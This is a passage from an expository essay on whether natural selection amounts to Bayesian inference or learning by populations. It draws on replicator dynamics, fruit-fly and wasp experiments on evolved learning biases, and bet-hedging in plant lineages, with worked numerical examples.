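Across 12,000 simulated runs of each method, the Bayesian learner's confidence levelled off after roughly 100 steps. The share of A took roughly 10,000 steps but fluctuated much less. Miller-Dickson and colleagues speculate that slow, steady change may help a population persist, because the population does not settle too soon on a type that could turn out to be inferior. They tested only an unchanging environment, so the simulations do not show whether this is true.

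The gap is smaller than it looks. One step is a single birth, so 10,000 steps are only about ten generations. The Bayesian learner was also given the two possible cases and exactly what each implied, and it could choose its own experiments. Miller-Dickson and colleagues ran another Bayesian learner that could observe only the births and deaths of an ordinary evolving population, and its error rate was close to that of the population's majority. A Bayesian learner that experimented on random mixtures did worse than the population.

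The majority is therefore a fairly good guide to which type is fitter, but its share is a poor measure of how confident one should be. The researchers counted errors over 150 steps, too few for A's share to rise above 65 percent however strong the evidence was.

### What a type is a hypothesis about

If shares are degrees of belief, each type must correspond to a proposition, and different authors choose different propositions. For Miller-Dickson and colleagues, the proposition is that the type is the fitter one. Akyıldız takes the share to be the probability that a single individual belongs to the type. On that reading, if 55 percent of the flies are odour-learners, a random fly has a 55 percent chance of being one. The share is correct whatever the environment is like, so it cannot be a belief about the environment.

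A more promising idea is that each type is a forecast of the environment, as in Lloyd's model, where each organism's way of extracting energy implies probabilities. Suppose that odours signal poison in some seasons and colours signal it in others. Odour-learners leave 3 offspring on average in an odour season and 1 in a colour season, and colour-learners leave 1 and 2. We can turn these numbers into forecasts by multiplying all fitnesses in odour seasons by 0.2 and all fitnesses in colour seasons by 0.4:

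| | Offspring in an odour season | Offspring in a colour season | Forecast: odour season | Forecast: colour season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odour-learners | 3 | 1 | 60% | 40% |
| Colour-learners | 1 | 2 | 20% | 80% |

The multiplication scales both types equally in any one season, so it does not affect how their shares change. The shares change exactly as a Bayesian's probabilities would if the Bayesian were deciding whether 60 or 20 percent of seasons are odour seasons.

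Such a translation is not always possible. Suppose odour-learners leave 3 offspring in both kinds of season, while colour-learners still leave 1 and 2. The probabilities of the two kinds of season must add up to one, so if one hypothesis gives the first kind a higher probability than its rival does, it must give the second kind a lower one. But odour-learners now leave more offspring in both kinds, so the two types cannot correspond to rival forecasts, and the spread of odour-learners is not evidence about the seasons.

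Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré (2026), in *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games*, prove this for two-player games, where the opponent's actions replace the seasons. With ordinary payoffs, the replicator equation has this Bayesian interpretation only if no strategy dominates another. One strategy dominates another if it does at least as well whatever the opponent does, and sometimes better. When a player has three or more strategies, the absence of dominance is not enough, and when the player has more strategies than the opponent has actions, almost no game has this interpretation. The same mathematics applies to fitnesses, so a population with many types and few kinds of season will hardly ever be a set of forecasts.

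Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also study a way of scoring strategies that has a Bayesian interpretation in every game. It treats a strategy's payoffs as a prediction of how many times the opponent will take each action, and scores the strategy by how probable that prediction is. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperator gets 3 against a cooperator and 0 against a defector, while a defector gets 5 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. Every mixture that contains both strategies ends in defection with ordinary payoffs, but in cooperation with the Bayesian scoring. The Bayesian scoring favors cooperation because defection has higher payoffs and so predicts more events, which makes its prediction less probable. In the Harmony game, where cooperation is dominant, the Bayesian scoring leads to mutual defection.

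The model describes one agent planning its next move, not a population of organisms, but it still bears on the claim that selection is inference. It shows that scoring strategies by payoff can shift a starting mixture in the opposite direction from scoring them by evidence. Organisms leave offspring according to their payoffs, whether or not those payoffs correspond to evidence for anything.

### Whether a share can be mistaken

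Even when the types correspond to forecasts, the population may not be the kind of thing that can be wrong, whereas a Bayesian reasoner certainly can be. Shalizi gives the example of a source that produces 0s and 1s, with the 1s always in unbroken runs of even length, and a reasoner who considers only hypotheses on which every finite sequence is possible. As the data accumulate, the reasoner's predictions of the next symbol become as good as they could be. But the reasoner is always wrong about whether 010 can occur, because it gives this impossible sequence a positive probability.

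It is much harder to say what would count as a mistake by the flies. Suppose a long run of odour seasons has raised the share of odour-learners to 90 percent, and then a colour season comes. If we weight the two forecasts in the table by the shares of the types, we get a 56 percent chance of an odour season. That was a poor prediction of this season, but it may be about right as an estimate of how common odour seasons are in the long run. If we instead treat the shares as a record of past seasons, they may contain no mistake at all. We could tell which of these a reasoner meant by looking at how they use the probability, for example which bets they accept, but nothing in the fly population uses the 56 percent.

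The fact that a population's shares follow the replicator equation does not help to settle whether they are beliefs. Suppose three puddles hold 50, 30 and 20 litres of water. On a hot day the largest loses three quarters of its water, the middle one loses half, and the smallest, which is in the shade, loses none. Their shares of the remaining water are 0.26, 0.32 and 0.42, the same as in the three-type example. Nobody would conclude that the puddles have become more confident about the shade. A defender of population beliefs can reply that puddles do not reproduce or adapt. That is true, but the match with Bayes' rule does not depend on either, so the defender would need another argument for why they matter.

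The defender might instead appeal to the accuracy of averages. Shalizi points out that when models make different mistakes, the error of their average prediction is smaller than the average of their individual errors. In the earlier example, half the flies start out expecting the odour to mean poison 80 percent of the time, and the other half 20 percent. If it means poison exactly half the time, every fly is off by 30 percentage points, but the average of their expectations is exactly right.

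No fly acts on that average, however. Flies with the higher expectation will tend to avoid too much good food, and flies with the lower one will tend to eat too much bad food. A biologist who measured the flies could use the average to predict the environment very well, but the average remains an aggregate attitude, useful only to an observer. In Suchow and colleagues' account of memory, by contrast, the person can act on the whole set of guesses.

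A population comes closest to using its own shares under frequency dependence. The share of hawks affects how well every hawk and dove does, and so which type spreads. But it has this effect only through the opponents each animal happens to meet, and it carries information about the population, not about food or the seasons.

We can treat the shares as an observer's summary, rather than as beliefs, without losing any predictions. Shalizi's results about which hypotheses win, Harper's results about stable mixtures and the comparison with particle filters all follow from the algebra, whether or not anything has a belief. To justify calling the shares beliefs, we would need to find something that uses them as a guide to the environment, or a process that has favoured whole populations because their shares matched the environment.

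### Whether a mixed population acts as one randomising player

Even if the shares are not beliefs, they might still amount to a policy. In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence in which systems learn from rewards, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action. If some animals in a population always play hawk and the rest always play dove, an animal drawn at random is as likely to play hawk as a single player who randomises between the two in the same proportions. Bouteiller and colleagues, who credit this observation to earlier work, infer that the evolving population "is itself a self-play learning agent", meaning a single learner that trains by playing against itself.

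They find a similar parallel in the other direction. Policy gradient, a standard learning rule for individual players, changes a player's preferences by a formula with the same form as the replicator equation. One learner can therefore look like a population of fixed strategies competing inside it. The two processes differ because the replicator equation changes action probabilities directly, whereas policy gradient changes the preferences from which the player calculates those probabilities.

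A population is equivalent to a policy for a single encounter with a random member, but the equivalence can fail over more than one encounter. A dove that meets the same hawk twice faces a hawk both times, whereas a randomising player might act differently the second time. If 500 hawks and 500 doves each act once, exactly 500 of the acts are hawkish. If 1,000 players each toss a coin to choose between the two actions, the number of hawkish acts typically differs from 500 by about 16.

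It is also unclear whether the population does anything. A randomising player has a mechanism, such as a brain or a random number generator, that selects its action. In the population, whatever brings two animals together does the selecting. The hawk then plays hawk, regardless of the share of hawks. We can use the equivalence to work out how often an opponent will meet each action, but not to identify an action that belongs to the population rather than to one of its members.

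The supposed learner also has no obvious goal. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a population of cooperators averages a payoff of 3. If a few defectors appear, each does better than the cooperators around it, so defection spreads until almost everyone defects and the average falls to about 1. A single player who set everyone's policy and wanted a high average would have kept to cooperation. Researchers in reinforcement learning can still call the population an agent, since it has a policy and a rule for updating that policy, but in that sense an agent needs no goal of its own.

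## Fruit flies that evolved what to learn easily

Hawks and doves inherit an action, but animals can also inherit a readiness to learn some things sooner than others. Biologists have altered this readiness in flies and wasps by controlling the conditions in which the insects bred. Because we know these insects' history, we can compare what they learn easily with what their ancestors encountered.

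Researchers long treated learning as one universal mechanism, according to *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster* (Mery, 2003). In 1966, John Garcia and Robert Koelling reported that rats readily connected taste with sickness but did not learn to avoid a sweet solution that came with a shock to the feet, which did not fit this view. Evolution could explain the difference, since bad food in the wild is more likely to cause sickness than foot pain, but an evolutionary explanation would be almost as easy to supply for any other result. Aimee Dunlap told UMSL (2014), her university's news site, that earlier explanations of prepared learning were "nothing more than Monday morning quarterbacking", meaning that they were devised after the results were known.

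### Forty generations of reliable and unreliable cues

Dunlap and Stephens set out to test a model in which what animals evolve to learn easily depends on reliability, or how dependably an experience with a stimulus predicts what will happen if the animal acts on it later. As an invented example, suppose a fly has encountered quinine, a bitter chemical that flies avoid, and must now choose between two places to lay her eggs. The odour that accompanied the quinine marks the worse place 90 percent of the time, and the colour that accompanied it does so 60 percent of the time, independently of the odour. A fly that learns only from odours chooses well 90 percent of the time. One that learns equally from both, and picks at random when they disagree, chooses well only 75 percent of the time. Learning about colour makes her choices worse, even though colour is a better guide than chance. Selection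 should therefore favour flies that learn readily about odours and slowly about colours.

In the experiment, females met quinine paired with a colour or an odour before choosing where to lay. The environments differed in how well each kind of pairing predicted where eggs would do well. Dunlap's doctoral thesis, *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009), describes the design as full factorial, meaning it combined each level of reliability for odour with each level for colour. After 40 generations, flies from environments with reliable odours learned better about odours than about colours, and flies from environments with reliable colours did the opposite. Dunlap and Stephens found that where only odour pairings had been reliable, the flies had become more sensitive to odour pairings and less sensitive to colour pairings.

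Sensitivity rose for one kind of cue and fell for the other, which suggests that selection altered how readily the flies learned about each. If selection had only made the flies cleverer, or made them dislike quinine more, they should have improved with both.

### Why this is not a fixed preference

The experiment was about how much a fly's behaviour changes after she encounters quinine. *Prepared Learning* (2024), a popular essay from the Independent Media Institute, describes the flies as having "learned" over 40 generations to lay their eggs in the more reliable place, which makes the result sound like an inherited preference for certain places.

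The difference is clearest in terms of priors. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a fly finds quinine on food with one odour and none on food with another, and that this experience is four times more likely if odour signals quinine than if it does not. A fly that starts with a prior of 0.1 that odour signals quinine has odds of 1 to 9. The experience multiplies these odds by four, giving 4 to 9, or a probability of about 0.31. A fly that starts with a prior of 0.5 has even odds, which become 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.80. If flies avoid an odour once they are more than half sure it signals quinine, only the second fly avoids it after this one experience.

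Before the meal, neither fly has a reason to prefer one odour to the other, because neither knows which odour will be paired with the quinine. The prior is about odours in general as signs. An inherited expectation about one particular odour would make a fly wary of that odour from the start, and we could hardly distinguish it from a fixed preference.

Changing which stimulus is paired with quinine lets experimenters tell whether flies have evolved to learn better or to dislike one stimulus. In *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, Mery and Kawecki (2002) put quinine in either an orange or a pineapple medium and favoured flies that still avoided that medium several hours later, when the quinine was gone. An inherited dislike of orange would have helped a fly only when orange was the bitter medium. The experiment ran for 51 generations, with eight selected and eight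 control populations of 150 flies each. The selected flies came to learn faster and remember better. They did not detectably improve at telling the stimuli apart, so sharper senses do not seem to explain the result.

*Regulatory and sequence evolution in response to selection for improved associative learning* (Kraaijeveld, Oostra and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with the same kind of control on *Nasonia vitripennis*, a small wasp that lays its eggs in the pupae of other insects. Females found hosts on either a yellow or a blue background and chose between the two colours a day later. Only those that chose the colour they had been trained on founded the next generation. Learning improved within ten generations in all four selected lines. An inherited preference for yellow could not have produced this result, because it would have made every wasp trained on blue choose the wrong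 colour.

Measuring what the animals prefer before training also helps. Burns and Saltz (2024), in *Species differences in learning about gustatory and visual stimuli*, gave each fly a choice between two stimuli, let it explore them with quinine added to one, and then repeated the first choice without quinine. Other flies went through the same stages with no quinine. A fly that avoids zigzags throughout has a preference, while a fly whose choice shifts after training in a way that the untreated flies' choices do not has learned.

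Selection can also produce fixed preferences. In a separate 30-generation experiment, Dunlap-Lehtilä varied the reliability of experience and how constant the best action was, and found that the two together determined whether learning evolved. If an inherited guess is right 80 percent of the time and experience is right 70 percent, a fly does better to ignore experience, even though experience would help an animal with no inherited guess. But Mery found that learning ability could evolve even where the same choice was always best, and that it sometimes sped up and sometimes slowed down the evolution of the unlearned response.

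### Whether the change is really in a prior

A prior is one way to model the evolved difference, and other models fit much of the same evidence. A third imaginary fly starts with a prior of 0.1 but overreacts, treating the bad meal as 36 times likelier if odour signals quinine than if it doesn't, so she also ends up at 0.80. One round of training would not distinguish her from the fly that started at 0.5, but a second round could. If both flies then meet equally strong evidence that odour does not signal quinine, the fly that started at 0.5 falls back to 0.5 and the overreacting fly to 0.1. Flies with a high prior should therefore give up what they have learned more slowly than flies with a high learning rate.

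The choice also depends on the stakes. A fly that stands to lose three times as much by laying on bad food as by passing up good food should avoid the odour at any probability above 0.25, so she would avoid it at 0.31, which was too low to change the other fly's behaviour. Learning also has drawbacks. Mery's improved learners did worse in other ways, whether or not they used their ability. Selection might therefore reduce learning about colour because its benefits are too small to make up for these drawbacks, without changing any expectation about colours.

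The fly may not represent probabilities. Lotem and Halpern (2025), in *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities*, treat prepared learning as the evolved tuning of simple memory mechanisms. In their example, the memory of an object gains one unit each time the animal sees it, loses a tenth of a unit per minute, and becomes permanent at four units. An animal that sees the object every five minutes forms a permanent memory within 30 to 40 minutes, while one that sees it once an hour never does. If genes increase the units gained from each encounter with an odour, the animal learns about odours quickly, and an observer can describe it as having a higher prior even though no part of the animal stores one.

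### How specific the evolved bias is

An evolved prior about odours should affect learning about odours in particular. Dunlap and Stephens's results support this, but other experiments have produced broader changes. The wasps selected only for learning about colours near hosts also got better at learning about other cues and other rewards. Mery and Kawecki's flies also did better than their ancestors on several other tasks, according to unpublished tests. The difference may be due to the experimental designs. Both of these experiments selected for learning about one kind of cue but not against learning about others, so a general improvement was as good as a specific one. In Dunlap and Stephens's factorial design, learning from the unreliable cue was harmful.

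Burns and Saltz looked for similar differences in two closely related species that had evolved in the wild. *Drosophila simulans* lives on many kinds of fruit, whereas *Drosophila sechellia* lives in the Seychelles, almost entirely on a fruit called noni that is toxic to most other flies. Both species avoided quinine, but *D. simulans* showed no sign of learning in any treatment. Other researchers had found that it learns to avoid odours paired with electric shocks. *D. sechellia* learned to avoid foods that had contained quinine, as expected, but it also learned to approach visual patterns that had been paired with quinine.

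This supports the idea that learning can evolve separately for different stimuli. It also shows how hard it is to infer the history behind a bias. No obvious feature of noni would make it useful to approach a pattern because it went with a bitter taste. Burns and Saltz did not set out to explain the difference, and they point out that it need not be adaptive. Experimenters in the laboratory know the history and predict the bias, while researchers studying wild populations mostly have to start from the bias. Direct tests remain few, and *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment* describes the literature as still small.

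### What the population has and does

In a population of flies that evolved to learn readily about odours, the best candidate for a state that tracks the world is each fly's readiness to learn. This readiness depends on how reliable odours were for her ancestors, and it counts as tracking, unlike a footprint, because her nervous system uses it when she meets quinine. The proportions of different types of fly in the population also depend on past reliability, but no fly's behaviour depends on them. Tests of average performance do not reveal these proportions, because an average can rise when every fly improves slightly or when a few improve a lot.

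It is harder to find a goal that belongs to the population. In Mery and Kawecki's experiment, each population had a fixed size of 150 flies, so better learning could not make it larger. Some flies' descendants replaced those of others, but the population itself gained nothing we could call success. Its only outputs were eggs, and each female decided where to lay her own.

There is also little holding the population together as a single system. A fly cut in half cannot learn, but if we divide the population at random between two vials, both of the resulting populations learn about odours readily.

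The population-level description explains more than a list of genes would. Kawecki and Mery (2006), in *Genetically idiosyncratic responses of Drosophila melanogaster populations to selection*, crossed five selected lines with each other in all ten combinations. Four of the crosses performed about as well as their parent lines, and the other six did worse. The lines had evidently become good learners through different genes, some of which did not work well together. A list of the genes in one line would therefore be a poor guide to the next, whereas knowing that all five had lived where learning was an advantage lets us predict that all five would learn well. But this prediction depends on a fact about the environment and about which flies bred in it, and we can state that fact without attributing a belief to any population.

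### Three readings of the evolved bias

One could say that the population has learned that odour is reliable, that each fly carries information about her ancestors' world, or that there is only a record of which flies survived and bred.

The word "learned" fits the population badly. Burns and Saltz note that researchers often define learning as a lasting change in behaviour that results from informative experience, which normally means that one individual has the experience and then behaves differently. Kawecki, in *Evolutionary ecology of learning*, adds that we cannot directly observe an animal's memory of its experiences and have to detect learning through changes in what it does. In a population, we can observe the supposed memory by counting genes, but it is hard to find anything that the population does with it.

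The reading would be more literal if lessons passed from parent to offspring. Lamarck thought habits could turn into instincts in later generations, and Darwin at first believed something similar. The control lines in the wasp experiment happen to test this. Their females had the same training as those in the selected lines, but the experimenters chose at random which of them would breed. Over ten generations, these lines did not get consistently better or worse at learning. Training had no visible effect on descendants unless it also affected which ancestors bred.

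A defender of population-level agency could reply that selection is simply how a population takes in experience. To distinguish this view from the claim that the learning bias belongs to individual flies, we would need a case where the state of the population guides behaviour. Suppose we put 50 flies that learn readily about odours in a vial with 50 that learn readily about colours, so that the population's average readiness is intermediate. If that average were a belief that guided the flies, they should start learning differently before any of them had bred. If the bias belongs to each fly, they should go on learning as before. Any biologist would surely expect the second outcome, and a defender who also expects it has no prediction left that distinguishes a belief of the population from the dispositions of its members.

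The second reading is more plausible as a literal claim. A researcher given a fly from an unknown treatment in the factorial experiment could test how she learns and guess, better than chance, how reliable odours had been for her ancestors. So the fly carries information about that reliability in an ordinary sense, and she also uses it. She can carry this information without representing her ancestors or anything else about the past.

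What we can infer about a population's ancestors from a learning bias depends on what else might have caused the bias. Zimmer (2014) reports an experiment in which Brian Hollis and Tadeusz Kawecki forced fruit flies to be monogamous. Males of this species normally compete for females, and after a few dozen generations without that competition the flies had become worse at learning. It would be wrong to infer from their poor learning that their ancestors had faced unreliable cues. An inference about reliability is safer in the factorial experiment because the researchers deliberately varied reliability and compared the results.

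The third reading covers both experiments, since in both some flies bred more than others. It also assumes the least, and the second reading does not contradict it. The two differ mainly in the questions they prompt. If we think of the bias as information about odours, we will want to test whether flies also learn quickly about odours their ancestors never met. We cannot predict the result from the record of survival alone, because it depends on which genes selection favoured and how they work. The wasps show why guessing is risky. An observer who took their bias to be about colours would not have expected it to extend to other cues.

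If odours suddenly stop being reliable in generation 41, the forecast is the same on every reading. The flies will go on learning about odours too readily, and flies with a weaker bias will then leave more offspring. Even a researcher who says the population holds a mistaken belief must wait for those offspring to see it corrected. No one can now try this with the flies that Dunlap's laboratory bred over dozens of generations. Cognition on the Wing's *Experimental evolution of cognition* reports that the laboratory lost its evolved populations when it shut down during the pandemic, although the data survived.

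### Whether the experimenter is the only agent

The experimenters chose how reliable each cue would be and arranged the environments to test a hypothesis, so they meet any reasonable definition of an agent. Whatever looks purposeful in the flies may seem to be only a reflection of the experimenters' purpose.

The experimenters' influence differed between experiments. In the wasp experiment, they tested females individually and let only the successful ones breed, as a dog breeder might. Dunlap and Stephens fixed how well the cues predicted good places for eggs, and let differences between the flies determine which ones left more offspring. In both cases the experimenters' intentions explain the conditions the insects lived under, but not how the insects responded. The response was not always what the experimenters intended, since the wasps also improved on tasks they had not been selected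 on, and Mery and Kawecki's populations reached similar results through different genes.

A change in the local vegetation could also make odours a better guide than colours for 40 generations. If it had the same effect on which flies bred, their descendants would learn about odours just as readily. Whether the population is an agent therefore does not depend on whether a scientist is involved.

Like the experimenters, each fly is an agent, if a modest one. A female that has encountered quinine on one medium lays her eggs on another, whether a scientist chose the safe medium or it occurred naturally in a rotting orchard.

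## Lineages that produce mixed offspring in uncertain environments

The flies could learn from the taste of quinine before they chose where to lay, but many organisms have to reproduce before there is any sign of what their offspring will face. The seeds of some desert plants wait different lengths of time before germinating, so a drought in any one year does not kill them all. Biologists call this bet-hedging. *Evolutionary bet-hedging in structured populations* (Overton and Sharkey, 2021) defines a bet-hedger as a strategy that has lower mean fitness than its rival but wins because its fitness varies less.

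*Bet-hedging in innate and adaptive immune systems* distinguishes conservative from diversified bet-hedging. A conservative bet-hedger has a single form that does tolerably well in most environments. A diversified one produces offspring of several forms, each suited to different conditions, so the mixture exists only across the offspring as a group.

### Why a mixture can win

A hypothetical annual plant reproduces asexually and makes four seeds. Each year is wet (A) with probability 0.6 or dry (B) with probability 0.4, regardless of previous years. Each seed is suited to one kind of year and survives only if it gets that kind. The A-fraction, q, is the fraction of a lineage's seeds suited to A years.

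A plant that makes only A-seeds has 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 surviving offspring on average, more than any other plant. But its whole lineage dies in the first B year. A lineage with an A-fraction of q is multiplied by 4q in an A year and by 4(1 − q) in a B year. Because growth multiplies, we find its long-run rate by averaging logarithms:

ln 4 + 0.6 ln q + 0.4 ln(1 − q)

The slope of this expression is 0.6/q − 0.4/(1 − q), which is zero at q = 0.6. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run therefore matches the proportions of its seed types to the probabilities of the years that suit them. The table compares five large lineages over a typical decade.

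| A-fraction | Expected surviving offspring per plant in one year | Descendants per founding plant after six A years and four B years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.40 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 2.24 | 440 |
| 0.6 | 2.08 | 1,252 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1,024 |
| 0.2 | 1.76 | 27 |

The A-only lineage has the highest expected size even over ten years, at about 6,300 descendants per founder, because it has a 0.6 percent chance of meeting ten A years in a row. It would then have more than a million descendants per founder, and otherwise it would have none.

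Gamblers face the same problem, since someone who stakes everything on the likelier outcome in every round maximises expected winnings but almost certainly goes broke. *Optimized Bacteria are Environmental Prediction Engines* (2018) credits the first theoretical analysis of bet-hedging to Kelly, who was writing about gambling. *A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution* (Rivoire and Leibler, 2013) gives a general formula for the case in which only offspring that match the environment survive. Long-run growth is the maximum reproductive rate, minus a term for how unpredictable the environment is, minus the divergence between the probabilities of the different environments and the proportions of offspring suited to each. A lineage cannot change the unpredictability, but it can eliminate the divergence by producing offspring in proportions equal to those probabilities.

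### Whether the decision-maker is the lineage or the individual

After enough years, the only plants left belong to lineages that made some B-seeds, although it is hard to see what an individual plant gains from making them. A B-seed has a 40 percent chance of surviving and an A-seed has 60 percent, so a plant that makes B-seeds lowers its expected number of surviving offspring. Making any B-seeds would be a mistake if we treated each plant as an agent trying to maximise that number.

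This is why some theorists regard the lineage as the rational decision-maker. On their view, its goal is long-run growth, its policy is the A-fraction, and individual plants are its stakes. Rivoire and Leibler do not go that far, but they call the long-term growth rate a "group-level" property, one that belongs to a population as a whole. Unlike the expected number of offspring in a single generation, this rate predicts which of two populations will outgrow the other.

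The argument depends on relatives sharing the same weather. If every seed fell in a place with independent weather, an A-only lineage would reliably multiply by 2.4 each year, and B-seeds would be a waste. *Bet-hedging against demographic fluctuations* (2017) finds that when a population is spread over patches, no mixture is worth having under some conditions. *Shared environmental risk selects asymmetric inheritance of a protective reserve* (2026) models parents that divide a protective reserve between their offspring. Differences between the offspring can raise long-term growth when relatives share risks, even though each individual, considered alone, faces the same conditions.

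To predict which strategy will outcompete the others, we need to know both each individual's chances of surviving and reproducing and how the fates of relatives are correlated. An insurer needs the same kind of information about houses on a flood plain, although the houses don't make decisions as a group. The need for this information is a good reason to track outcomes for the whole lineage, but not yet a reason to call the lineage a decision-maker.

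Another approach keeps the individual as the agent. Grafen's *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging* defends treating evolved organisms as if each were maximising something, and it handles bet-hedging by counting offspring relative to the rest of the population. Suppose nearly all the plants have an A-fraction of 0.6, so they average 2.4 surviving offspring in an A year and 1.6 in a B year. A plant that makes only B-seeds has four survivors in a B year, which is 2.5 times the average. Since B years have a probability of 0.4, its expected relative success is 0.4 × 2.5 = 1. A plant that makes only A-seeds has the same expected relative success, 0.6 × 4/2.4 = 1. B-seeds are less likely to survive, but each survivor counts for more because fewer seeds survive in a B year.

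If the population made 80 percent A-seeds instead, a plant that made only B-seeds would have an expected relative success of 2, and one that made only A-seeds would have 0.75. Individual advantage can therefore explain why selection pushes the population back towards 60 percent A-seeds. It explains less well why each plant makes a mixture. When the population is at 60 percent, a plant that makes only A-seeds has the same expected relative success as one that makes a mixture, even though all the descendants of the first will die in the next B year. We have to follow the lineage for more than one generation to see this difference.

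### Three clones and a Bayesian

Selection can also move a population towards a better mixture when no lineage changes its own mixture. Suppose three clones, each a lineage of genetically identical plants, have fixed A-fractions of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. They start in equal shares and then go through two A years and a B year.

| | Share of 0.2 clone | Share of 0.5 clone | Share of 0.8 clone | A-fraction of the population's next seeds |
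|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| After A | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| After A, A | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| After A, A, B | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

To get the last row, we square each clone's A-fraction for the two A years and multiply the result by its B-fraction for the B year. This gives 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 for the first clone, and 0.125 and 0.128 for the others. Dividing each product by their total, 0.285, gives the shares. The A-fraction of the whole population is the average of the clones' A-fractions, weighted by these shares.

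Suppose a Bayesian considers three hypotheses equally likely: that 20, 50 or 80 percent of years are A years. After seeing A, A and B, the Bayesian gives them probabilities of 0.11, 0.44 and 0.45, and predicts an A year with probability 0.60. The match between selection and Bayes' rule now extends to what the population produces. Its next crop of seeds has the same proportions as the Bayesian's prediction, although every clone still makes seeds exactly as it did at the start.

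Selection matches Bayes' rule exactly only if the population is very large, seeds inherit their clone's A-fraction unchanged, and a clone's relative success does not depend on how common it is. For the crop to equal the Bayesian's prediction as well, all clones must make the same number of seeds per plant and meet the same weather, and all matching seeds must survive while all others die.

If half of the mismatched seeds survived, the clones' shares would still follow Bayes' rule, but the 0.8 clone would correspond to the hypothesis that 60 percent of years are A years. Its seeds would survive at a rate of 0.9 in A years and 0.6 in B years, and 0.9 is 60 percent of the sum of those rates. The population's A-fraction would no longer match the Bayesian forecast. After A, A and B, it would be 0.54, while the corresponding Bayesian would predict an A year with probability 0.51. The best A-fraction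 would rise to 0.8, and if at least two thirds of mismatched seeds survived, it would be best to make only A-seeds.

In the original example, the population reaches 0.60, the true probability of an A year, by coincidence. Three A years in a row would have taken it to 0.73. In the long run the 0.5 clone takes over, because it grows faster than the other two when 60 percent of years are A years. After 60 A years and 40 B years, it makes up more than 99.9 percent of the population, and the population's A-fraction is back at its starting value of 0.50. A Bayesian restricted to the same three hypotheses would end up there too. But a person who kept seeing 60 percent A years could think of a fourth hypothesis, whereas the population would need a mutation.

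The average of 0.60 has a real effect because it determines how many plants survive the next year, whereas nothing used the fly population's average forecast. But this effect is only the sum of the two clones' separate contributions. One clone contributes seeds at 0.2 and the other at 0.8, and neither rate would change if the other clone were absent.

### Learning within a lineage

Xue and Leibler, in *Evolutionary learning of adaptation to varying environments through a transgenerational feedback*, propose a mechanism by which a lineage could adjust its own mixture. Whatever form the parent took becomes somewhat more common among its offspring than it would otherwise have been. Nakashima and Kobayashi (2021), in *Acceleration of Evolutionary Processes by Learning and Extended Fisher's Fundamental Theorem*, state the rule as an equation. For two forms it is

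new A-fraction = (1 − α) × old A-fraction + α × (1 if the parent was an A, 0 if it was a B)

The learning rate α is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a lineage of our plants starts with an A-fraction of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1. After an A year all the survivors are A-plants, so the A-fraction of their seeds becomes 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.55. A second A year raises it to about 0.60, and a B year then lowers it to about 0.54. The A-fraction changes within a single clone, so the change does not require rival clones with other fractions.

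The plants don't need to sense the weather or communicate with each other. Each plant only has to pass on its A-fraction, adjusted for the form it took. This works because the survivors are not a random sample. A plant that is alive after a wet year was probably suited to it. Nakashima and Kobayashi call this survivorship bias and say it drives the learning. If every form left equally many offspring, a parent's form would carry no information about the environment, and the same rule would make the fraction change at random.

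They tested the rule in a simulation with three environments, which occurred with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and three forms to match. An individual left four daughters if it matched its environment and one if it did not. The population began with a single individual that was equally likely to take any form, and was capped at 30. Over 50 generations, the most successful line of descent improved faster under the learning rule than under two rules that changed the mixture at random. By generation 1,500 its mixture had settled at about 0.92, 0.04 and 0.04, close to the exact optimum of about 0.87, 0.07 and 0.07. The best mixture is more lopsided than the environment because mismatched individuals still leave a daughter.

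Nakashima and Kobayashi also prove that, on average, a lineage's record of its ancestors' forms points in the direction that increases growth fastest. A lineage that learns slowly enough will therefore reach the best mixture. Its gain from each adjustment depends on how much its members' fitness varies. In a constant environment, a lineage that makes only one form can learn nothing about the others, so it must produce some less successful offspring to learn which form is best.

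Even when learning works, the lineage grows more slowly than one that always has the ideal fraction. In the plant example, a learning rate of 0.1 makes the A-fraction fluctuate around 0.6, typically by about 0.11 in either direction, which reduces growth by about 3 percent a year. The fixed 0.5 clone loses only 2 percent, so it would outgrow this learner. A learning rate of 0.01 reduces the loss to about a quarter of a percent, but the lineage then takes about 70 years to halve its distance from the right fraction. Learning is most useful to a lineage that starts far from the best mixture, or whose odds change slowly enough for it to keep up.

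Xue and Leibler suggest that known forms of epigenetic inheritance, in which organisms pass on states other than DNA sequences, could in principle carry out the rule. Their argument is theoretical and gives biologists something to look for, but it is not evidence that any lineage learns this way.

### What is worth passing on

Rivoire and Leibler ask more generally what parents should transmit if selection can shape inheritance itself. In their model, each individual inherits a number and develops a trait whose value is close to it. The best value shifts over time, and individuals leave fewer offspring the further their trait is from it. Random variation can enter during development, in which case it is lost when the individual dies, or during transmission, in which case descendants inherit it. They calculate which combination of the two kinds of variation gives the fastest long-run growth.

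If one generation's environment does little to predict the next, variation that arises in development is better than inherited variation. Every individual then inherits the same value, and the lineage produces the same spread of traits in each generation. If successive environments resemble each other, inherited variation becomes worthwhile because offspring benefit from what made their parents successful. When fluctuations are small, no variation is best. A population can therefore be well adapted to a changing environment without evolving further.

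Rivoire and Leibler then let the parent's own trait influence the number it passes on, as in Xue and Leibler's mechanism. The best strength for this feedback falls to zero if successive environments are unrelated or if the environment does not vary. This agrees with the plant example, where the years are independent and a lineage that already had the right fraction would do worse by adjusting it. They also compare using a signal from the environment to shape the parent's own trait with building it into what the offspring inherit. The second becomes better when environments are strongly correlated over time. The model leaves out the resources needed for the machinery that any of these schemes would require.

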